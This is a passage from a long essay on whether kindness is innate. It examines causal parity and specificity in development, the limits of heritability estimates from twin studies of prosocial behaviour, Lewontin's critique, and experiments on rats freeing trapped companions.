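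Their most contested claim is causal parity, that genes have no privileged role setting them apart in kind from the other causes of development. The obvious objection is that genes contain information about the adult animal, like a plan, while food and warmth only help carry it out. The psychologist and philosopher Susan Oyama rejected this idea in her 1985 book *The Ontogeny of Information*, and Griffiths and Gray consider her rejection perhaps the best-known part of the theory.

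They support it with the mathematical theory of communication, in which a signal carries information about a source when their states are correlated and the conditions connecting them stay fixed. Which factor counts as the source depends on which one the observer lets vary. If a gardener plants many varieties of bean in the same soil, the heights of the plants give her information about their genes. If she plants genetically identical cuttings in different soils, the heights give her information about the soil. By this standard, every factor that affects development is a source of information about the outcome.

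The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a more demanding standard. In his view, a gene carries information about whatever natural selection favoured it for. A variant of the haemoglobin gene spread in some human populations because it protects against malaria, so it carries information about malaria resistance. Griffiths and Gray reply that natural selection has also shaped other things that parents pass on. If aphids evolved ways of giving bacteria to their young because the bacteria help aphids feed, the bacteria also carry information in Maynard Smith's sense.

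Griffiths and Gray accept that genes have a unique role as templates for proteins, and a distinct role in regulating the chemistry of the cell. They deny that these differences justify treating genes as the source of the organism's form and everything else as raw material. Critics of parity sometimes attack the cruder claim that all causes of development are alike, which Griffiths and Gray do not make and which is much easier to refute.

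### The missing premise

Many people who have read about this work draw a quick conclusion from it:

1. Every trait develops from genes and environment together.
2. So no trait comes from genes alone or from the environment alone.
3. So "innate" has no clear meaning.

The first line is true, and the second follows from it. Gottlieb gives an example of how closely genes and environment can interact. Rats of one laboratory strain develop high blood pressure and are used as a model of the human condition. In 1987 two researchers gave newborn pups of this strain to normal mothers to suckle, and the pups did not develop high blood pressure. Neither did normal pups suckled by mothers of the high-pressure strain. The condition developed only when both the pup and the mother were of that strain.

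The third line needs another premise, and there are at least two candidates. One is that "innate" means "produced by genes without help from the environment". The argument would then show that nothing is innate, but not that the word lacks a clear meaning. The phrase "older than his own mother" has a clear meaning even though it is true of nobody. Hardly anyone who now defends the idea of innateness uses the word this way. Johnston, who sides with Lehrman, calls it "entirely uncontroversial" that genes and environment both contribute to the development of behaviour.

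The other candidate is causal parity, the claim that genes never play a distinctive kind of role. If that is true, we cannot sort traits by whether genes played such a role in them, which would be a serious problem for anyone who defines "innate" by what genes do. But parity needs a separate argument. It does not follow from the first line, because two causes can both be necessary and still play different roles.

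Even parity would not rule out every meaning of "innate". A trait can be typical of the species whatever the relative roles of genes and food in producing it, and "not learned" means that one psychological process was absent, which is not a claim about genes. To reach the third line, the critic has to add that no such meaning is worth having. This reopens the dispute over how the various properties are related, which facts about development alone cannot settle.

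Some philosophers therefore suspect that both sides can be right and differ only in their interests and emphasis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes scientists who explain an organism by its internal properties from those who explain it by its surroundings. Fiona Cowie objects that this view makes the disagreement between researchers like Lorenz and Lehrman look trivial. She has a point, because those two disagreed about what we can learn from a bird raised alone, and Gottlieb's experiments bear directly on that question.

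### Necessary causes can do different jobs

The philosophers Kenneth Waters (2007) and James Woodward (2010) developed the most direct reply to parity. A cause is specific to the extent that different values of it produce correspondingly different values of the effect. In Woodward's example, nobody hears a broadcast unless a radio is on and tuned to a station, so the switch and the dial are both necessary. But the dial is the more specific cause because turning it changes what the listener hears, while the switch only turns the sound on or off.

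Waters applied a similar idea to how cells make RNA, the working copy of DNA. A bacterium needs an enzyme called RNA polymerase to make any of its many different RNA molecules. The same enzyme copies different genes, so the differences between those molecules come from the DNA, not the enzyme. In this process the enzyme is like the switch and the DNA is like the dial, although the cell needs both.

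In 2015 Griffiths and several co-workers proposed measuring specificity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a cause has *n* equally likely settings and each leads to a different outcome, its specificity is log₂ *n*. A switch with two settings scores 1, and a dial with sixteen stations scores 4. DNA has four possible letters at each position, so a stretch of 300 letters could in principle score 600 for its effect on the RNA copied from it. The argument from information is therefore weaker than it looks. Although the beans' genes and the soil may both be sources of information about the plants, one source can supply far more than another.

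This reply refutes the claim that necessary causes must play equal roles, but it doesn't show that genes are always the specific causes, even inside the cell. Plants and animals often cut up the RNA copy of a gene and join selected pieces, and the choice of pieces affects which protein results. Gottlieb (2007), in *Probabilistic epigenesis*, cites an estimate that one human gene may produce up to five proteins in this way. Waters accepts that in such cases DNA is not the only specific cause.

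A cell's position in the embryo can also be the specific cause of a difference. Gottlieb describes cells from the upper part of an early frog embryo that become nerve cells if left in place but can become skin if an experimenter moves them, even though their genes are the same in both places. The example shows that the specific cause of a difference need not be a difference in genes. It does not show that childhood or culture has such an effect, because the surroundings in this case are inside the animal.

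A high score also applies only to one particular effect. DNA is highly specific for the order of the parts in a protein, but a great deal happens between the making of a protein and a child's decision to share a biscuit. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observe that genes can vary in indefinitely many ways, while most other inherited resources have only a few possible states. Griffiths and Gray make a similar point in reply: we should count the different outcomes for the organism, and many changes in DNA make no difference to the organism. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves name language as one other system with unlimited variety. A child's language comes from the people around her, and it is specific enough to give her thousands of particular words.

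### Permissive causes and environmental causes that are specific

Psychologists who think that much of the mind is innate often make a related reply. They call an environmental cause permissive if development needs it but its details make no difference to what develops. Oxygen is permissive for learning to talk. A child needs it to survive, but breathing thinner air does not change which language she learns. If the environment is merely permissive for a trait, they argue, something within the organism must explain why the trait takes the form it does.

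The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from research on kinship terms. Young children tend to think that an uncle is someone who looks like the uncles they know. At around age four, they come to understand how a whole set of kinship terms works. The change comes all at once, and at about the same age in societies with very different kinship systems. Children need relatives and words for them, but the details of the kinship system don't seem to determine whether or when the change occurs.

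The philosophers Slobodan Perovic and Ljiljana Radenovic point out that this finding is compatible with everything that Lehrman's successors claim about how genes and environment build the brain. It shows that the change in four-year-olds depends strongly on structure already in place, but leaves open how that structure developed. Psychologists who present such evidence rarely study the genes involved, so they need further evidence to conclude that genes specified the structure. Someone who tested ducklings only after they hatched could similarly make the mistake of concluding that genes specified their preference for the mallard call.

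Environments are not always permissive. In turtles whose sex depends on the temperature of the eggs, siblings can differ in sex because one developed in a warmer part of the nest. Gottlieb lists incubation temperature among the ordinary environmental conditions that affect gene activity, with the sex of various reptiles as the result. Warmth is permissive in that the eggs need some of it to develop at all, but within the range they can survive, temperature also determines whether they become males or females, both of which are healthy and normal.

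Temperature only selects between two courses of development that the turtle's genes already make possible, so it scores at most 1 on the measure in bits. But a gene on the Y chromosome has much the same function in humans. It starts male development in an embryo that would otherwise usually develop as a female. Anyone who counts that gene as a specific cause of a boy's sex should therefore also count the temperature of the nest as a specific cause of a turtle's.

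The call preferences of young birds are a closer comparison with psychological traits. Gottlieb's silenced ducklings came to prefer a chicken's call or a wood duck's, depending on which they had heard, so sound was a specific cause of the preference. His experiments with different speeds alone would not have established this, because they show only that the normal preference requires a narrow range of sounds, just as a lock may require one particular key.

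*When sounds come alive*, a review of how animals detect living things by sound, describes an experiment that varied an internal cause. Researchers transplanted developing neural tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, and the chicks began to prefer quail calls. The transplanted tissue differed from the chicks' own in more than its genes, so the experiment doesn't isolate a genetic cause. But it shows that something inside the animal can be as specific a cause of this kind of preference as what it hears. A single pair of labels would not describe both results well, and a researcher who looked at only one experiment could easily overestimate the cause it varied.

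### What this means for kindness

The argument from development rules out one thing people may mean by calling kindness innate, which is that a child would become kind whatever happened to her. No psychological trait develops that way. Rhesus monkeys that the primatologist Harry Harlow raised without companions grew up unable to deal normally with other monkeys, and Griffiths and Gray note that severe social deprivation has well-documented effects on young primates, including humans.

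It also limits what anyone can conclude when young children help without being taught. If nobody told a group of toddlers to help, rewarded them for it or showed them how, researchers can rule out instruction, reward and example, but not the effects of the care each child has had since birth. This care may have nothing to do with a child's own kindness. But it is easy to overlook, as the embryo's voice was, because every child who survives to take part in a study has received it.

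The argument does not establish that children learn to be kind, or refute the claim that human kindness rests on evolved drives. Those drives could need a childhood to develop and still be a specific cause of kindness that other kinds of mind would lack. But we cannot infer that they are such a cause from the fact that kindness appears in nearly every child, because nearly every child has also been cared for.

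Causes may play different roles in the four parts of kindness. Suppose twin girls grow up in separate foster homes, one in a village where people take in strangers and the other in a village where people avoid outsiders. Both girls are loved and come to care when someone near them is hurt, but only the first would give her coat to a stranger. If most such pairs turned out this way, affection might be a permissive cause of the motive, and the company a child keeps might be a specific cause of its range.

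To find out how care affects children's concern for others, researchers would need two kinds of comparison. Studying children who have had very little care can provide evidence about whether concern for others requires it, but cannot show whether different kinds of good care lead to different kinds of concern. To test that, researchers would have to compare children who were all well looked after, but by people who differed in whom they were willing to help.

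## Why heritability does not measure how innate kindness is

To put a number on how innate kindness is, people usually use heritability estimates from research on twins. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and its environments, that is associated with genetic variation. A study of Israeli seven-year-olds, for example, estimated the heritability of kindness at 47 per cent. That figure describes differences among children, so a father can't conclude from it that nature supplied nearly half of his daughter's kindness and that he must supply the rest.

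### How twin studies estimate heritability

Variance measures how much the members of a group differ. It is the average of their squared distances from the group's average. In the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the total variance in a trait, *V*<sub>P</sub>, is the sum of the variance due to genetic differences, *V*<sub>G</sub>, and the variance due to environmental differences, *V*<sub>E</sub>. Heritability is *V*<sub>G</sub> / *V*<sub>P</sub>, a number between 0 and 1.

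To estimate heritability, researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins. Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home as their twin. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

They divide the variance into three shares. *A* is the genetic share, *C* is the share due to surroundings that twins have in common, such as their parents' income, and *E* is the share due to whatever makes twins differ, including errors of measurement. The correlation between identical twins, *r*<sub>MZ</sub>, should then equal *A* + *C*. The correlation between fraternal twins, *r*<sub>DZ</sub>, should equal *A*/2 + *C*. Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives

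*A* = 2(*r*<sub>MZ</sub> − *r*<sub>DZ</sub>).

The father's figure comes from Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*. They asked the mothers of 183 pairs of twins 21 questions about each child's prosocial behaviour, which includes helping, sharing, comforting and the feelings that go with them. Three of the questions formed a scale called kindness, although it mainly concerned a positive outlook on other people. Scores on this scale correlated at 0.81 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. The formula gives a genetic share of 0.42, with 0.39 for the shared environment and 0.19 for the rest. A statistical model that used the data more fully gave 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. With so few twins, the model's estimate of the genetic share is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.75.

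The scale for practical help shows how the formula can fail. Identical twins correlated at 0.54 and fraternal twins at 0.01, which would make helping 106 per cent heritable. The formula assumes that the effects of genes simply add up, so that sharing half as many variants produces half the resemblance. Some effects depend on particular combinations of variants, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins often don't. Knafo-Noam and colleagues found signs of such effects for helping. A mother who rates both twins may also compare them and exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins. Using their main model, the researchers estimated the heritability of helping at 44 per cent.

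Twin studies also assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Knafo and Plomin consider this assumption reasonable given the evidence, but warn against treating the results as more precise than they are.

### What twin studies have found about prosocial behaviour

In the largest of these studies, *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, Knafo and Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of 9,424 pairs of British children at the ages of two, three, four and seven. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, used ratings by mothers in South Korea for what they described as the first such study of a non-western population. Knafo, Israel and Ebstein (2011), in *Heritability of children's prosocial behavior and differential susceptibility to parenting*, combined mothers'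 ratings with an experiment in which they recorded whether children helped when asked and whether they helped without being asked.

| Study | Twins | Source of the scores | Genetic share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knafo and Plomin | 9,424 pairs at age 2 | Parents | 32% on average |
| Knafo and Plomin | The same group at age 7 | Parents | 61% |
| Knafo and colleagues (2011) | 168 pairs, about 3½ years old | Experiment and mothers | 34% to 53%, depending on the measure |
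| Hur and Rushton | 514 pairs aged 2 to 9 | Mothers | 55% |
| Knafo-Noam and colleagues (2015) | 183 pairs aged 7 | Mothers | Helping 44%, sharing 67%, empathic concern 76% |

In the British group, the contribution of the twins' shared environment fell from 47 per cent at age two to 3 per cent at age seven, and teachers' ratings at seven largely agreed. This does not mean that kindness becomes more innate as children grow, because a seven-year-old has had five more years of experience. Much of that experience takes place outside the home and may differ between siblings, which Knafo-Noam and colleagues suggest is one reason the shared environment accounts for so little by age seven.

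Heritability estimates also depend on the source of the ratings. *Parental and Genetic Contributions to Prosocial Behavior During Childhood*, a review of this research, reports higher estimates of genetic influence from parents' questionnaires than from observation. Adults don't agree closely about the same child. In *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, which followed families from pregnancy, parents' and teachers' ratings of seven-year-olds correlated at only 0.22. Children may behave differently at school and at home, or the adults may notice different things. In either case, a heritability estimate based on mothers' ratings applies to kindness as mothers see it.

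The apparent link between empathy and kind behaviour can also change when researchers observe children instead of asking their mothers. In the Israeli study, mothers who described a child as empathic also tended to describe the child as helpful and generous. A single factor underlay all these ratings, and genetic differences accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in it. Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008) instead watched 409 pairs of toddlers respond to an adult pretending to be in pain. In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, they attributed the link between empathy and prosocial behaviour mainly to the environment. Both results may be right, since these children were younger. Alternatively, a mother's general opinion of her child may influence all her answers.

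Heritability estimates may also depend on whom the child helps. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports an experiment in which twins did a task either for themselves or for their co-twin. When the children worked for themselves, identical twins performed more alike than fraternal twins. When they worked for each other, the two kinds of pair were about equally alike, which by the formula means a heritability near zero. The researchers thought the twins were returning each other's efforts. A heritability estimate for helping one's twin may therefore be weak evidence about helping a stranger.

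### Traits that everyone has, and traits that everyone learns

Even if all these estimates were exact, they would leave out whatever children have in common. Genes are plainly important in the development of a head, but people do not vary in how many heads they have, so the heritability of that number is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The number of fingers varies a little, and if most of that variation comes from accidents with saws and machinery, its heritability is low even though genes are just as important for growing hands.

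Every child might come to care about somebody, just as every child has a head. If so, a twin study could investigate only why some children care more than others. The observed toddlers became more empathic and more helpful on average between 14 and 36 months, but adding the same amount to every child's score would leave the twin correlations the same. Most people who ask where kindness comes from want to know about this kind of development, from babies who help nobody to toddlers who do.

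The reverse mistake is to take high heritability as evidence that a trait is unlearned. If all parents in a town taught their children to share, equally well and in the same way, the children would still learn at different speeds, partly because their genes differ. Since the lessons wouldn't vary, genetic differences could account for all the differences in how readily the children share. Sharing would then have a heritability of 1, even though every child had learned it.

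Finding that a trait is somewhat heritable doesn't distinguish it from other traits either. Stewart-Williams's *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* summarises a meta-analysis of 2,748 publications covering more than 14 million twin pairs, and lists among its main findings that every trait is partly heritable. If "heritable" meant "innate", every trait in those publications would be innate to some degree.

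### An example with two genotypes

Heritability can also change even if the children's genes stay the same. Suppose half the children have genotype G1 and half have G2, and each child grows up in one of two environments. In E1, adults send children away when they try to help with the cooking or the animals. In E2, adults let them join in. The table gives each child's score for helping.

| | E1 | E2 |
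|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2 | 8 |
| G2 | 5 | 5 |

Each row is a norm of reaction, the range of outcomes that one genotype produces across different environments. How much G1 children help depends heavily on how adults treat them, while G2 children help the same amount in both environments.

If everyone lives in E1, G1 children score 2 and G2 children score 5. The average is 3.5, each child is 1.5 points from it, and the variance is 2.25. All of the variance is genetic, so the heritability is 1. If everyone lives in E2, G1 children score 8 and G2 children score 5, and the variance and heritability are the same as in E1. But G1 children help less than G2 children in E1 and more in E2, so a geneticist who had studied only E1 might wrongly conclude that G1 makes children selfish in any environment.

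If the genotypes and environments are mixed evenly, the four scores, 2, 8, 5 and 5, are equally common and average 5. Their squared distances from the average are 9, 9, 0 and 0, so the total variance is 4.5. Each genotype averages 5, so the main effect of genotype (its average effect across the environments) contributes nothing. Children in E1 average 3.5 and children in E2 average 6.5, so the environment contributes 2.25, which leaves another 2.25 to explain.

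Statisticians call this remainder gene–environment interaction. It is the variance left after adding the average effects of genotype and environment, and it arises here because the same change in environment has a large effect on one genotype and none on the other. Biologists also say that genes and environment interact to mean that both take part in development, which is true of every trait, including those with zero statistical interaction.

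Heritability has now fallen from 1 to 0, although neither norm of reaction has changed. If nine children in ten live in E1, heritability is 47 per cent, the figure the father read. It is also 47 per cent if nine in ten live in E2, but then the other genotype has the higher average.

A twin study of the evenly mixed population would not show that the genetic main effect is zero. Suppose twins always grow up in the same environment and the genotypes of fraternal twins correlate at 0.5. Identical twins would then have identical scores, and fraternal twins' scores would correlate at 0.75, so the formula would give a heritability of 0.5. It counts the whole interaction as genetic because the interaction makes identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

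### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the general problem in 1974, when psychologists were using heritability to argue that schooling could do little about differences in IQ. His paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes.

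The same is true of a G1 child in E2, whose score is 8. She would have scored 2 in the other environment, so her environment made a difference of six points. A G2 child in her place would have scored 5, so her genotype made a difference of three. Both figures correctly describe what would have happened otherwise, but they can't be shares of her helpfulness, because they add up to nine, one more than her score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Elliott Sober among those who took up this point. In 1988 he defended Lewontin's criticism of using the analysis of variance to assess what genes contribute to an individual's traits.

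According to Lewontin, geneticists tried to avoid the difficulty by asking how much of the variation in height was associated with genetic variation, instead of how much of a person's height came from genes. He thought many people then treated the answer to the new question as an answer to the old one. As the example shows, the answer to the new question depends on which genotypes and environments are common in a particular place and time.

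He also rejected the common explanation that environmental variance is the variance that would remain if everyone had the same genotype. In the mixed population, the environment contributes 2.25 of the total variance of 4.5. If every child had genotype G1, half would score 2 and half 8, and the variance would rise to 9, because all the children would be sensitive to their surroundings.

In another of Lewontin's examples, genes influence skin colour, employers may discriminate by skin colour, and people who are turned away for jobs earn less. A heritability study would therefore show a genetic influence on economic success. Something similar could happen with kindness if some babies are easier to soothe for genetic reasons, their parents are gentler with them as a result, and that gentleness teaches them to be kind. Knafo-Noam and colleagues acknowledge that twin studies include such effects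 in the heritability estimate, since the difference in treatment starts from a genetic difference.

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study norms of reaction instead. He gives real examples from an experiment by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, who measured how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their lines crossed on the graph, as those of G1 and G2 do. Researchers can't draw such graphs for kindness, because they can't raise many copies of one child in different homes. This seriously limits Lewontin's proposal, but it doesn't make heritability a good substitute.

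### What heritability can predict

Some philosophers think critics have dismissed heritability too quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Neven Sesardic as heritability's strongest defender and describes more cautious defences by others, but it reports that most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) suggests that Lewontin and Sesardic disagree partly because they have different concepts of genetic causation.

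A good reply to Lewontin is that policy rarely creates entirely new environments. It usually gives more people something that others already have. On this view, if helping is highly heritable in a country, then existing differences in upbringing have little effect on it, and sending more parents to classes that some already attend will not increase it much.

This prediction can be right if the norms of reaction are roughly parallel, so that a given change of environment has about the same effect on every genotype. If the scores in the example were 2 and 5 for G1 and 5 and 8 for G2, moving any child from E1 to E2 would add three points. Lewontin accepts that when effects are additive like this, the analysis of variance does reveal how the causes work. The prediction also requires that children with certain genotypes aren't concentrated in certain environments, and that the new policy only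 moves children among environments that are already common.

Even when the norms are parallel, heritability is an awkward guide to how much a better environment would help. With an even mixture, it is 50 per cent. When nine children in ten live in E1, it rises to 74 per cent because fewer children have the better environment, although moving a child to E2 still adds three points. A factor that accounts for a small share of the variance can also have a useful effect. Suppose upbringing accounts for 20 per cent of the variance and its effects are additive. Because a standard deviation is the square root of the variance, an upbringing one standard deviation better than average raises a child's expected score by √0.2, or about 0.45, of a standard deviation, which is a noticeable improvement for one child.

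Even if a study finds little interaction in the existing population, the norms of reaction may not stay parallel outside it. If nearly everyone lives under similar conditions, the study may cover only a short stretch of each line. Lewontin's example of a new environment is the treatment of inborn errors of metabolism, which are disorders caused by a single faulty gene. A trait can have a heritability of 1 until a simple change in the environment lowers it.

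Breeders make sounder use of heritability when they predict the effects of selection. If the heritability of weight is 0.3 and a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes 10 kilograms heavier than the flock's average for their sex, she can expect their lambs to grow up about 3 kilograms heavier than average under the same conditions. This prediction requires narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the additive effects of genes. Lewontin accepted such predictions, but he thought humans change genetically far too slowly for the predictions to matter much to human welfare.

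### Single genes and the response to upbringing

Crossing norms of reaction would be easier to study if researchers could identify the genes responsible. In the early 2000s, psychologists began to report single gene variants that seemed to alter how children responded to their upbringing. The best-known work, by Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues, concerned antisocial behaviour. Knafo and colleagues looked for a similar effect on prosocial behaviour in 167 children, using a gene for a dopamine receptor, a molecule that lets brain cells respond to dopamine. One version of the gene contains a short sequence repeated seven times.

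Across all the children, the mothers' warmth, negativity and unexplained punishment were not significantly related to prosocial behaviour. But among children with the seven-repeat version, more positive mothers rated their children as more prosocial, and children whose mothers punished them more without explanation helped more of their own accord. Neither relation appeared in the other children.

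The second result is surprising, and chance may explain one or both results. Three measures of parenting and three of prosocial behaviour make nine possible pairs, or eighteen when the children are divided by genotype. At the usual threshold for significance, about one in twenty comparisons will appear significant even when no real relation exists. Claims of this kind have a poor record in psychiatry, where most early reports were positive but most attempts to replicate them failed.

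Research on prosocial behaviour does little to counter that record. In *Genetic and environmental contributions to children's prosocial behavior*, Knafo-Noam, Vertsberger and Israel (2018) say there are few molecular studies and recommend methods that examine the whole genome. Such methods have shown that a single variant usually has a very small effect. In studies of cognitive ability, for example, a variant typically explains less than 0.04 per cent of the variance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the same is true of kindness, researchers would need about 20,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such variant, even if they tested no others. They would usually need even more people to detect a difference in its effect between one kind of home and another.

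These claims are weak, but children may still differ in how they respond to upbringing. Thousands of genetic variants could each make a child slightly more or less sensitive to how adults treat her, and a study of one gene in 167 children would miss nearly all of their combined effect.

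## What experiments on helping show

Researchers can study how upbringing affects helping by controlling which rats grow up together, but they can't assign babies to different homes. In one experiment, they raised rats of one strain among rats of another, then counted how many freed a trapped stranger of each strain. Experiments with children usually vary only what an adult does in the minutes before a child has a chance to help, so they reveal much less about upbringing.

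### Rats that open a door

Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put two male rats in a square arena half a metre wide. One could move freely, while the other was in a clear plastic tube 25 centimetres long, with slits that let the rats smell and touch each other. The free rat could open the tube by pushing the door from the top or the side, or by lifting it with its snout. If it hadn't done so after 40 minutes, the experimenter opened the door halfway so that the trapped rat could get out. Both rats then stayed in the arena until the end of the one-hour session.

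The researchers repeated this daily for 12 days, without training the free rats or giving them food for opening the door. They called a free rat an opener if it opened the door on two days in a row and at least three times in all. About 30 per cent of the trapped rats opened the door from inside, so the researchers put them back and blocked their way to the door.

All the free rats were Sprague-Dawleys, which are white. The trapped rats were either also white or Long-Evans, a strain often called hooded because of its black head and shoulders.

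| Company the free rat had kept | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | Its cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| White rats | Hooded strangers | 4 of 16 |
| A hooded cagemate | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A hooded cagemate for two weeks, then a white one | Hooded strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Hooded rats from birth | White strangers | 1 of 8 |
| Hooded rats from birth | Hooded strangers | 5 of 8 |

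White rats freed strangers of their own strain from a tube about as readily as they freed their cagemates, although they met a different stranger every day. They left most strangers of another strain, hooded rats, in the tube. After sharing a cage with one hooded rat for two weeks, they became more likely to free hooded rats, including ones they had never met.

White rats might still favour their own strain by nature and learn to make exceptions. To test this, the researchers moved newborn white pups into hooded litters. Each pup had one white littermate at first, but in most cases the researchers removed it about a week after birth, before the pups' eyes had opened. After weaning, each white rat lived with a hooded littermate. At two months old, seven of the eight left white strangers in the tube. The eighth had spent 11 days with another white pup, longer than any of the others, and was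 the only one whose eyes had opened before the two were separated.

### What the rats had learned

The experiment varies which rats a rat has lived with, then measures whether it helps other rats and which ones it helps. If "innate" means that white rats will favour white rats regardless of which rats they have lived with, the fostered rats are evidence against it. Even lifelong exposure to their own fur and smell didn't lead them to help other white rats.

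"Learned" describes only part of what happened. A white rat that lived with a hooded rat could learn what hooded rats look, smell and sound like, and perhaps that they are safe to sleep beside. But during those two weeks it never saw a hooded rat in a tube, and nobody rewarded it for letting one out. Living with one hooded rat also didn't teach it to treat all the others the same way. An animal that helped only individuals it knew would have ignored hooded strangers after the same two weeks with the same cagemate.

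So experience determined which rats they helped, but through a rule they did not acquire in those two weeks, which is roughly to help rats of any kind they have lived with. Neither "innate" nor "learned" fully describes the rats' choices, because the choices depended on both the experience and the rule.

The experiment doesn't show where the rule came from. Every rat had been raised by a mother among littermates, and may have learned from them that familiar kinds of rat are good company. Lehrman's objection to isolation experiments applies here too.

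Natural selection could also have favoured such a rule. Schweinfurth (2020), in *The social life of Norway rats*, reports that wild rats live in colonies, sometimes of more than 150 animals, and direct most of their aggression at intruders. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that social animals usually live with relatives. A rat that helped familiar kinds would therefore mostly help its kin, without needing to recognise kinship. The rats' choices, like the ospreys' fishing, could then be an adaptation that depends on experience. This history is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

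### How strong the evidence is

The researchers compared the fostered rats that met white strangers with those that met hooded ones (1 of 8 against 5 of 8) and reported a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. They used a chi-square test, which is unreliable for such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives 0.12.

The comparison with ordinary white rats is much clearer statistically. Ten of 12 ordinary white rats freed white strangers, against 1 of 8 fostered rats, and Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.005. But the two groups differed in more than the strain they grew up with, because the fostered rats had also changed mothers. The fostered rats were more anxious, spending about 33 seconds of every minute in the corners of an empty arena, compared with 25 for the others. Those that did open the door began on about the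 eighth day instead of the fourth or fifth. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that they also needed a group of white pups fostered by white mothers.

Anxiety is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because five rats that were also foster-reared freed hooded strangers. The result also agrees with the one from adult rats that were not fostered but lived with a hooded cagemate for two weeks. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a rat's companions affect which strangers it frees. But the claim that a white rat without white companions has no tendency at all to help its own strain is based on only eight animals.

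Later work by some of the same researchers gives more evidence of the bias in ordinary adult rats. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, 6 of 8 white rats freed a cagemate, while none of 8 freed an unfamiliar hooded rat. However, *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 articles and found that many failed to report basic information about the animals, their housing or the procedure. Such omissions can be serious, because the result may depend on which animals were housed together.

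### Relief or company

Opening the door helps the trapped rat, but the free rat's motive is harder to establish. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the free rat is affected by the trapped rat's distress and opens the door to end it. They note that rats that opened the door had spent more time beside the closed tube than other rats did, and fought less with the trapped rat once it was out. But the two rats then spent the rest of the hour together, so a rat that wanted company would also have had a reason to open the door.

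Alan Silberberg and his colleagues therefore changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate area. According to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, untrained rats took significantly longer to open the door when doing so didn't bring them into contact with the trapped rat. In another version, the free rats couldn't open the door, but they didn't try any less. Perhaps they were simply interested in the tube because their cagemate was in it.

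The critics also doubt that the trapped rat needs rescuing. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, describe an experiment in which rats that had been locked in such a tube for ten minutes learned to press a lever to get back in. In their own experiment, rats that had been confined in several sessions still spent more time in and near the open tube than chance would predict. Rats burrow and may like tubes. This is a serious objection, although a rat that enters a tube it can leave may still dislike being trapped in one.

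In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the door of a tube. The rats then opened it more often and sooner for a trapped cagemate than when the tube was empty, so attraction to the tube doesn't explain why rats open it for one another.

Other experiments used water, which rats dislike. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats opened a door for a rat in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry. If they had only wanted company, they should have opened the door in both cases. The same paper reports that rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, opened a container to get chocolate but did not free a trapped cagemate, which suggests that rats have to be upset themselves before they help.

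That finding makes simple sociability less likely, but it doesn't establish concern for the other animal. A rat might open the door to end something unpleasant for itself, as a man might pick up a crying baby so that he can get some sleep. *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment in which free rats that could retreat to a dark room took longer to release a trapped rat than those that had to stay. The rats may therefore have helped partly to relieve their own discomfort, although the dark room could also have distracted those that had access to it.

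### When the rats stay apart

The dispute about motive also affects what the experiments show about which rats a rat will help. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) put a clear divider with holes across the arena, so that a released rat came out on the far side. Five of 8 white rats freed a white cagemate, and 4 of 8 freed a hooded stranger. None of 8 learned to open an empty tube. The researchers then tested 56 hooded rats of both sexes with hooded cagemates or white strangers. Just over half became openers, again with no significant difference between cagemates and strangers.

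In this version, adult rats helped strangers of a strain they had never lived with. Ruzal and colleagues suggest that the divider made the stranger less threatening. If so, the older experiments may have measured which rats a free rat was willing to share an arena with, and familiarity would change that willingness. A white rat that left a hooded stranger in the tube might have been avoiding a fight.

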